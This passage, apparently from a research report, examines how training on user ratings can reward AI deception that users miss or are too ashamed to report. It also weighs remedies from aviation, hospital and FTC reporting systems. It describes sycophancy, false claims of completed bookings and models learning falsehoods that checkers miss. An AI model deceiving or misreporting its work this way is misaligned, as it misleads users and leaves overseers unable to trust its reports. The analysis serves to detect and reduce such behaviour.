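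The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to make a moral judgement on the user's behalf. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. Opus 4.5 classified every reply as disempowering or not. They then had a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best of a few replies, then the best of many. If the model preferred disempowering replies, their share of its picks should rise as it had more replies to choose from.

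The share barely changed. The preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in users' ratings. In these conversations, training against the preference model would probably have left the problem roughly as it was.

The preference model was also trained for honesty and harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how one trained only on thumbs data would behave. A disempowering reply can also be true. Telling a user outright that a partner is "toxic" could count as disempowering even if the description were fair. The grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, which would make any real effect harder to see.

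### Would training favour deception that users are ashamed to report?

The evidence so far concerns deception that users like or don't notice. A more specific worry is that training would favour lies that people are too ashamed to report over lies they would report freely. Suppose an assistant falsely tells some people that it has booked them a table and others that their novel is good enough to publish. A diner with no table may complain at once, but a writer whom many literary agents have turned down may be too ashamed to complain.

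Suppose 30% of users find out in both cases, and 90% of the diners who find out are willing to say so, but only 50% of the writers who do. If silence scores 0 and the rates are otherwise the same as before, the false booking scores 0.008 and the false praise scores 0.02. Training would favour the false praise, the more embarrassing lie, by 0.012.

But if only 20% of diners found out instead of 30%, the false booking's score would rise by 0.014, to 0.022. In this example, a 10-point fall in r raises a lie's score more than a 40-point fall in a. Shame only silences people who have found out, whereas a fall in r both removes complaints and adds thumbs-ups. Training on incomplete feedback should therefore mainly favour lies that people don't discover. Shame matters more when most people do discover the lie. If 90% found out in both cases, the embarrassing lie's advantage would be 0.036.

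For training to favour embarrassing lies in particular, four conditions have to hold.

1. Complaints must lower the score. If the developer counts only positive reactions, it makes no difference whether users are ashamed.

2. Users must find out before the developer collects the data. Composer's five-hour cycle would miss a writer who needs six months to learn the truth, and silence from shame can't matter if any complaint would have come too late.

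3. Shame must suppress complaints about some lies more than others. If it suppressed all of them equally, training would still favour deception over honesty, but it wouldn't favour the embarrassing kind.

4. The difference must be large enough to learn from. With the rates above, the developer would need about 3,100 conversations of each kind before a gap of 0.012 stood out from chance. If users rated a tenth as often, it would need about 31,000. A large developer has that many conversations about common subjects, but not about rare ones.

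No known study has tested whether this happens. The evidence that shame reduces complaints comes from fraud victims, and the training experiments used simulated users who felt no shame. Anger at being misled could also outweigh any shame.

A simulation like that of Williams and colleagues could test, with few resources, whether scoring silence as 0 leads a model to tell more embarrassing lies. Every simulated user would learn of the lie before rating the conversation, but half would keep quiet only if the lie was embarrassing. The researchers would score silence as 0 in one run and leave the silent conversations out of training in another. If embarrassing lies became more common only in the first run, the scoring would be the cause. This would show how such silence affects training, but not how many real users keep quiet.

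### Other rewards can outweigh the ratings

A reasonable reply to the whole argument is that ratings are only one signal among many. In the more cautious version of their training, Han and colleagues gave the Love Reaction score a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for a helpfulness score based on annotators' judgements and 0.3 for safety. If another reward penalises false claims, that reward may not have to catch many of them.

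In the restaurant example with r = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the false claim beats the honest reply by 0.10. Suppose the ratings have a weight of 0.3, so that this advantage shrinks to 0.03, and a fact-checker takes away a full point whenever it catches a false claim. Honesty then wins if the checker catches more than 3% of them. (If the developer stretches the ratings to the same scale as its other rewards, as is common, the checker has to catch more.)

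Developers can catch almost all failed bookings without complaints, because they have the error messages that users never saw. Cursor measures whether the code that Composer writes stays in the user's project, which also doesn't depend on users complaining. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting. For example, a user who searches for another restaurant an hour after a failed booking has revealed the failure without reporting it.

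This reply is weaker where nobody can check the answer. A fact-checker can't establish whether a colleague is jealous, so it misses false claims about that, and the ratings determine which answer is rewarded. A model may also learn the kinds of falsehood that the checker misses, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered out false confirmations. OpenAI's primary reward discouraged sycophancy, but adding other rewards was enough to make the model sycophantic.

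### When to use, down-weight or exclude the ratings

Since r differs between subjects, a developer should decide separately for each one.

| Feedback | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Ratings of results that users can test at once, such as code that fails to run | Use |
| Complaints about falsehoods that a reviewer has confirmed | Use as examples of what to avoid |
| Ratings of tone, length or clarity | Use at a low weight, among answers that have passed a factual check |
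| Thumbs-ups for an agent's reports on its own work | Exclude unless logs confirm the report |
| Thumbs-ups for claims nobody can check, such as what a friend secretly thinks | Exclude |
| Silence | Don't count as approval or as evidence of accuracy |

A confirmed complaint is good evidence that an answer was false, even if many similar complaints are missing, but a thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased when they clicked. Developers can therefore keep the complaints about a subject and exclude the thumbs-ups, though a model trained this way will learn most about the falsehoods that people report.

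The developer can check whether ratings of answers on a subject are safe to use by having reviewers assess a few hundred rated answers, then calculating the average scores that honest and misleading ones would receive. If it also assigns a score to unrated answers, it needs an estimate of how many of them were misleading. If misleading answers score at least as well as honest ones, it should exclude the ratings. If honest answers score only slightly better, giving the ratings a low weight is safer, since a more persuasive model's misleading answers could score higher than its honest ones.

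Meta made limited use of user feedback in training its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) trained models to predict thumbs-ups and other reactions, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to react to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Meta therefore used annotators' judgements as the main reward, and used the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers when it selected training examples.

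The weight given to user ratings also matters. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on Love Reactions from 0.1 to 0.3, the gain in reactions grew from 9.7% to 28%, but the loss of helpfulness grew from 4% to 16%. The model trained at 0.3 also said "bye" four times as often as the original, because people often send a heart as they leave. A developer can train versions at several weights, including zero, and count how many users each version misled in a random sample of conversations. It should choose the highest weight that doesn't mislead more users than a weight of zero, and check vulnerable users separately, since harm to 2% of people hardly changes an average. If even the lowest nonzero weight misleads more users, the developer should leave the ratings out of training and use them only for monitoring.

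## Changing feedback channels so that misled users report

A developer can get more reports from misled users by helping them find out that an answer was false (which raises the recognition rate, r), making the mistake easier to admit (the admission rate, a), or making a report easier to send (the submission rate, s). The table applies these changes to the invented example of 10,000 misled users.

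| Change | Complaints |
|---|---|
| None (r = 0.3, a = 0.6, s = 0.02) | 36 |
| r rises to 0.6 | 72 |
| a rises to 0.9 | 54 |
| s rises to 0.04 | 72 |
| All three | 216 |

Even if every user who found out they had been misled were willing to report it, complaints would rise only to 60. The submission rate could rise far more, because 98% of willing users send nothing.

### Helping users find out

Thumbs buttons appear as soon as the assistant answers, when users know least about whether the answer is true. A developer can ask again later about what happened, with a question such as "Did the restaurant have your booking?" The right delay depends on the subject. A day is enough for a recipe, but a tax return may take months.

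*RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used an assistant to decide whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction, and rated it again after learning more about the outcome. When the assistant had been trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction fell significantly between the two ratings. A version trained on feedback that took some account of outcomes got higher second ratings. But the researchers told participants the outcome, which many real users never learn. Asking users later therefore works best for results they can see for themselves, though the question may also prompt some to check.

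Users should be able to change an old rating, which ChatGPT's interface did not allow in 2023 and 2024. The developer should keep both ratings with their dates, because a change from thumbs-up to thumbs-down often means the answer was convincing but false. It should also request feedback from a random sample of users, including those who never rate answers, and email the request to those who have stopped using the product. The email's subject line shouldn't mention what the user asked about, such as a rash or a debt.

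When a reviewer confirms that an answer was false, the developer can search for other conversations containing the same claim and send those users a correction. This helps users who would never have found out that they were misled. But the search can also match conversations where the claim was true. For example, a visa may last 90 days for one nationality and 180 for another, so a careless notice could replace a true belief with a false one. A person should check a sample of the matches before the developer sends anything.

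When a developer notifies users that an answer was false, it learns little about the answer from their complaints. The notice should instead ask whether the user believed the answer and what they did because of it. The developer should also count these replies separately from other feedback, or the notices will make it look as if quality has fallen.

### Making a mistake easier to admit

The effects of wording in fraud surveys suggest that an embarrassed user would find it easier to press a button labelled "This answer was wrong" than one labelled "I was misled", because the first describes the answer rather than the user.

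Anonymity is harder to offer, because a report without the conversation gives a reviewer little to check. A compromise is to let users attach only the passage they are complaining about, and to remove their name before anyone reads the report. Selecting passages may also make reports more useful. In the writing experiment by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, people said specifically what to change in 66% of their comments with ChatGPT and 91% with the modified version, which let them highlight text. The modified version had several other new features, so highlighting may explain only part of the increase.

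Relatives and colleagues can report a case without the misled user having to admit anything. They often know about it, since far more fraud victims tell family or friends than tell the police. They may also notice a false belief that the user still holds, so their reports can help when r is low as well as when a is low.

A form for third parties should not require an account. It should ask what the chatbot said and how the person knows, including whether they have seen the conversation. The developer can't show the person reporting the user's chats or confirm that the user has an account, and some reports will come from people with a grudge, such as a former partner. The developer can still treat a report as a lead and test whether its model gives the same answer to similar questions. At work, a colleague who finds an invented figure in a document could report it without naming the person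 who relied on it.

### No-blame reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators have a similar problem, because pilots and air traffic controllers may hide mistakes for which they could lose their licences. In August 2001, Denmark made it mandatory to report flight safety problems, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecutions based on what people reported. According to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75%.

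The rise is weak evidence for the no-blame rule, because reporting became compulsory at the same time. It also started from an unusually low level. In 1997, a freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of its reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). If reports stayed at that level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of the 1996 figure.

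Something similar happened in the Netherlands after prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then sent 50% fewer reports, according to Moxon in the news outlet FlightGlobal.

Neither country had a comparison group, but the two falls suggest that people quickly stop reporting when they learn that a report can be used against them or made public. A chatbot developer that leaked its users' reports might see a similar fall. A no-blame message would probably help less than in aviation, because chatbot users risk looking foolish rather than being prosecuted.

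Pilots also report for reasons other than protection. The United States has a confidential reporting system that offers conditional immunity from enforcement, and it received 94,302 reports in 2017. In an article, the pilots' association AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity, and credits the reports with helping to clarify an instruction that controllers give pilots before landing.

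Nurses in one survey wanted protection more than convenience when reporting. For *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nurses at a Chinese hospital about needle injuries and other contact with patients' blood. Of 392 nurses who had been exposed, 232 had left at least one case unreported. In that group, 59.1% said a no-blame policy would help, 58.6% chose anonymous or confidential reporting, and 48.7% chose shorter forms. But 57.3% also wanted an assurance that reporting wouldn't affect their appraisals, a worry that chatbot users don't have.

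Changes in people's behaviour are stronger evidence than their opinions about what would help. Tang and colleagues cite a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous, confidential electronic system, though the system may also have been easier to use. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes a package of education, extra ways to report, changes in how the hospitals managed reports, and better feedback to staff at two Australian hospitals. Reporting rose significantly afterwards, but it is unclear which parts of the package caused the increase.

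The Cochrane review by Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, found only four studies that met its standards. Reporting improved significantly in two of them, though in one only from nine months after the change. The reviewers concluded that the studies were too limited to guide practice.

### Making reports easier to send

The best field evidence comes from the FTC, which redesigned its website for fraud reports on 22 October 2020. On the old site, people went through seven steps and could tell their story only at the sixth. An early notice that the agency couldn't resolve individual complaints made many feel they were wasting their time. The new site had only two steps, and people told their story in the first. It also had clearer categories, including "something else", and a message on the front page that reports help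 to protect the community.

Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the FTC launched its new site. They fitted a straight line to each period, adjusted for the day of the week, and measured the gap between the lines on the launch date, a method economists call regression discontinuity in time. The FTC had not announced the site in advance, and the amount of fraud is unlikely to jump overnight, so the gap should reflect the launch.

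Completed online complaints rose by 28% (about 33% when the estimate, which comes from a model of the logarithm of complaints, is converted exactly). Telephone complaints to the FTC and complaints to two other organisations did not change significantly, so the rise was not simply part of a general increase in fraud reporting.

The rise came from more visitors finishing the form. The share who completed a complaint rose by about 7 percentage points, while neither the number of visitors nor Google searches leading to the site increased. Together, these figures imply that only a fifth to a quarter of visitors had completed one before. A chatbot developer should therefore record how many users open its report form and where they give up.

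The FTC issued a press release on launch day, so the 28% includes any immediate effect of publicity. That effect was probably small, because when the agency publicised the site again in March 2021, complaints rose by only 4%, which could be due to chance.

The redesign changed the mix of complainants only a little. Grosz and Raval estimated race from people's names and zip codes and found that complaints rose by 32% among white people, 33% among Asian people, 22% among Hispanic people and 20% among Black people. The easier form did not close the gaps that Raval had found earlier, but it did bring in more complaints from the kinds of area where victims had been least likely to complain. Both can be true because Raval's measure of how readily people in an area complain also depends on income, education and household size.

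Complaints also became 36% shorter, and their language was simpler by about one school grade. People who find writing harder may have started to complain, or the new form may have left people with less to explain. More people gave optional details, and the share who stated their age rose by 13 percentage points.

The topics of complaints changed more than the makeup of the people complaining. Complaints about telemarketing rose by 66% and complaints about impostors by 53%. Most people who get such calls lose no money, and someone who hung up on an impostor has nothing to be ashamed of. An easier chatbot form might likewise attract mainly users who spotted the false answer at once. But the share of the site's complainants who reported losing money did not change significantly, so the site seems to have also gained reports from people who were taken in. The study can't show how much of the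 change came from reduced effort, reduced shame or the new message about protecting the community.

Hospital evidence on shorter forms shows a similar but smaller effect. *Speak Up For Safety* describes how a children's hospital unit, and then a whole institution, offered staff a form with seven required fields instead of 16.

The median number of reports of all kinds rose by 17%, from 188 to 220 a month. But staff training ran alongside the new form, and *Speak Up For Safety* links the most notable increase to the training.

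Users also need a reason to think someone reads what they send. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* follows trainee doctors at a hospital that added one measure after another.

| Measure added | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| More education | 5.8 |
| Support from the hospital's leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback to those who reported | 12.3 |
| Money | 16.6 |

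Education brought the largest increase in the researchers' figures, although they attribute the most significant increase to feedback, which told doctors what had changed because of their reports. The differences between the measures were not statistically significant. The order also matters because each measure was added to the earlier ones.

A chatbot developer could reply to a report with "A reviewer confirmed that this answer was wrong" and say whether it has fixed the problem. It could publish a monthly list of confirmed errors. It could also ask users for reports. One inexperienced user told Sharma, Zhang and colleagues that ChatGPT "never asked me to" give feedback.

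### Testing a new form

The FTC launched its site for everyone at once, so Grosz and Raval had to compare one period with another. A chatbot developer can do better by keeping the model fixed and giving a random half of its users the new form. Both halves then get misleading answers at the same rate, apart from chance, so a difference in reports must come from the form.

Because reports are rare, the test has to be large. If p₁ is the share of conversations that lead to a report with the old form and p₂ the share with the new one, the number of conversations needed in each half is about

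n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 0.10% to 0.13%, n is about 200,000 conversations in each half, producing about 200 reports with the old form and 260 with the new one. If reports were ten times rarer with both forms, each half would need about two million conversations.

The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one of the two forms, so that nobody switches between them. Reports from the same person are not independent, so the test needs more conversations if a few heavy users account for many of them. It should also run for several weeks, because some people will at first click a new button out of curiosity.

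Reviewers who don't know which form a report came from should then check each one. Suppose they get these results.

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 260 |
| Confirmed misleading answers | 120 | 125 |
| False alarms and other complaints | 80 | 135 |

Reports rose by 30%, but nearly all the extra ones were false alarms or complaints about something else. The number of confirmed cases differed by five, with a margin of error of about 31, so the new form may still have helped. Detecting a 30% rise in confirmed cases would take about 330,000 conversations in each half.

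### Working out why reports rose

Counts of reports are harder to interpret over time because the model, the users and the form may all change. In the early 1980s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before it lost most of its controllers in a 1981 strike. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports and found many missing from the FAA's database. Near-collision reports had been rising. The FAA had entered reports only after an inspector investigated them, and some never reached its headquarters. It later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

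From 1985 the FAA logged every near-miss report as soon as it arrived, and pilots' reports reached 758 that year, but there were only 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Pilots could report any encounter they believed was a near miss, whatever the distance, and more air traffic probably also led to more reports. Developers should likewise log user reports when they arrive and mark them as confirmed later. Otherwise, a backlog of unreviewed reports will look like a drop in problems.

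When a developer adopts a new form, it can leave a random 5% of users on the old one and compare their reports with regular checks of randomly chosen conversations.

| Cause of the rise | Reports from users on the old form | Misleading answers in the random checks | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new form makes reporting easier | No change | No change | Similar |
| News coverage helps users spot falsehoods | Rise | No change | Similar |
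| The model misleads more people | Rise | Rise | Similar or higher |
| More false alarms | Rise only if the form isn't the cause | No change | Falls |

Several causes can affect the number of reports at once. In autumn 2002, Denmark's regulator began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Christensen's figures for private flying show 23 reported incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may first have taught pilots to report incursions and then helped to prevent them. Pilots may also have tired of reporting, which nobody can rule out without an independent count.

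### Checks that do not depend on users

Automated review can cover far more conversations than people could read. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations using Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis tool. A model rated each conversation and grouped similar ones, and the researchers worked from summaries of the groups. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

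At rates that low, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are misleading, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 misleading conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct. The developer can subtract the expected false alarms to estimate the total, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the developer assumed 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate about 2,100 misleading conversations, about twice the true number.

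People can measure false alarms by checking a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to measure because people would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations to find one. Testing the reviewer on conversations with known errors takes less work, though invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones. A reviewer built from the same model as the assistant may also repeat its mistakes. If both models have the wrong length for a visa, the reviewer will approve the wrong answer.

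Expert audits can catch such errors. With the users' consent, a doctor, lawyer or other specialist checks a random sample of answers against reliable sources. The cost limits the sample size, and a small sample can miss a rare problem. If an expert finds no misleading answers in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 conversations in every million. Two experts should check some of the same answers to show how often they disagree, although they could agree and both be wrong.

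When an assistant carries out tasks, the developer can compare what it said it did with the log of what it actually did. A program picks out each action the assistant claimed to have taken and looks for the matching entry.

| What the assistant said | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I booked a table for Friday" | No booking request | False |
| "I booked a table for Friday" | A request that failed | False |
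| "I booked a table for Friday" | A booking for Saturday | Wrong day |
| "I booked a table for Friday" | A booking for Friday | Supported |
| "I read the whole contract" | The first ten of 40 pages opened | False |

This check doesn't require judging what the user believes, but it can be wrong. It raises a false alarm if the assistant used a system that the log doesn't cover, and it fails to flag a booking that the restaurant later lost. The developer can measure both kinds of error by having people compare a few hundred claims with outside records, such as the restaurant's own bookings. The check also can't test advice or opinions.

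With each of these methods, it is easier to establish that an answer was false than to find out how it affected the user. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they can stop taking a medicine, the transcript looks the same whether they ignore the advice or fall ill a month later. To find out, the developer has to follow up with a random sample of the people who received such answers, and some will be too embarrassed to say what happened.
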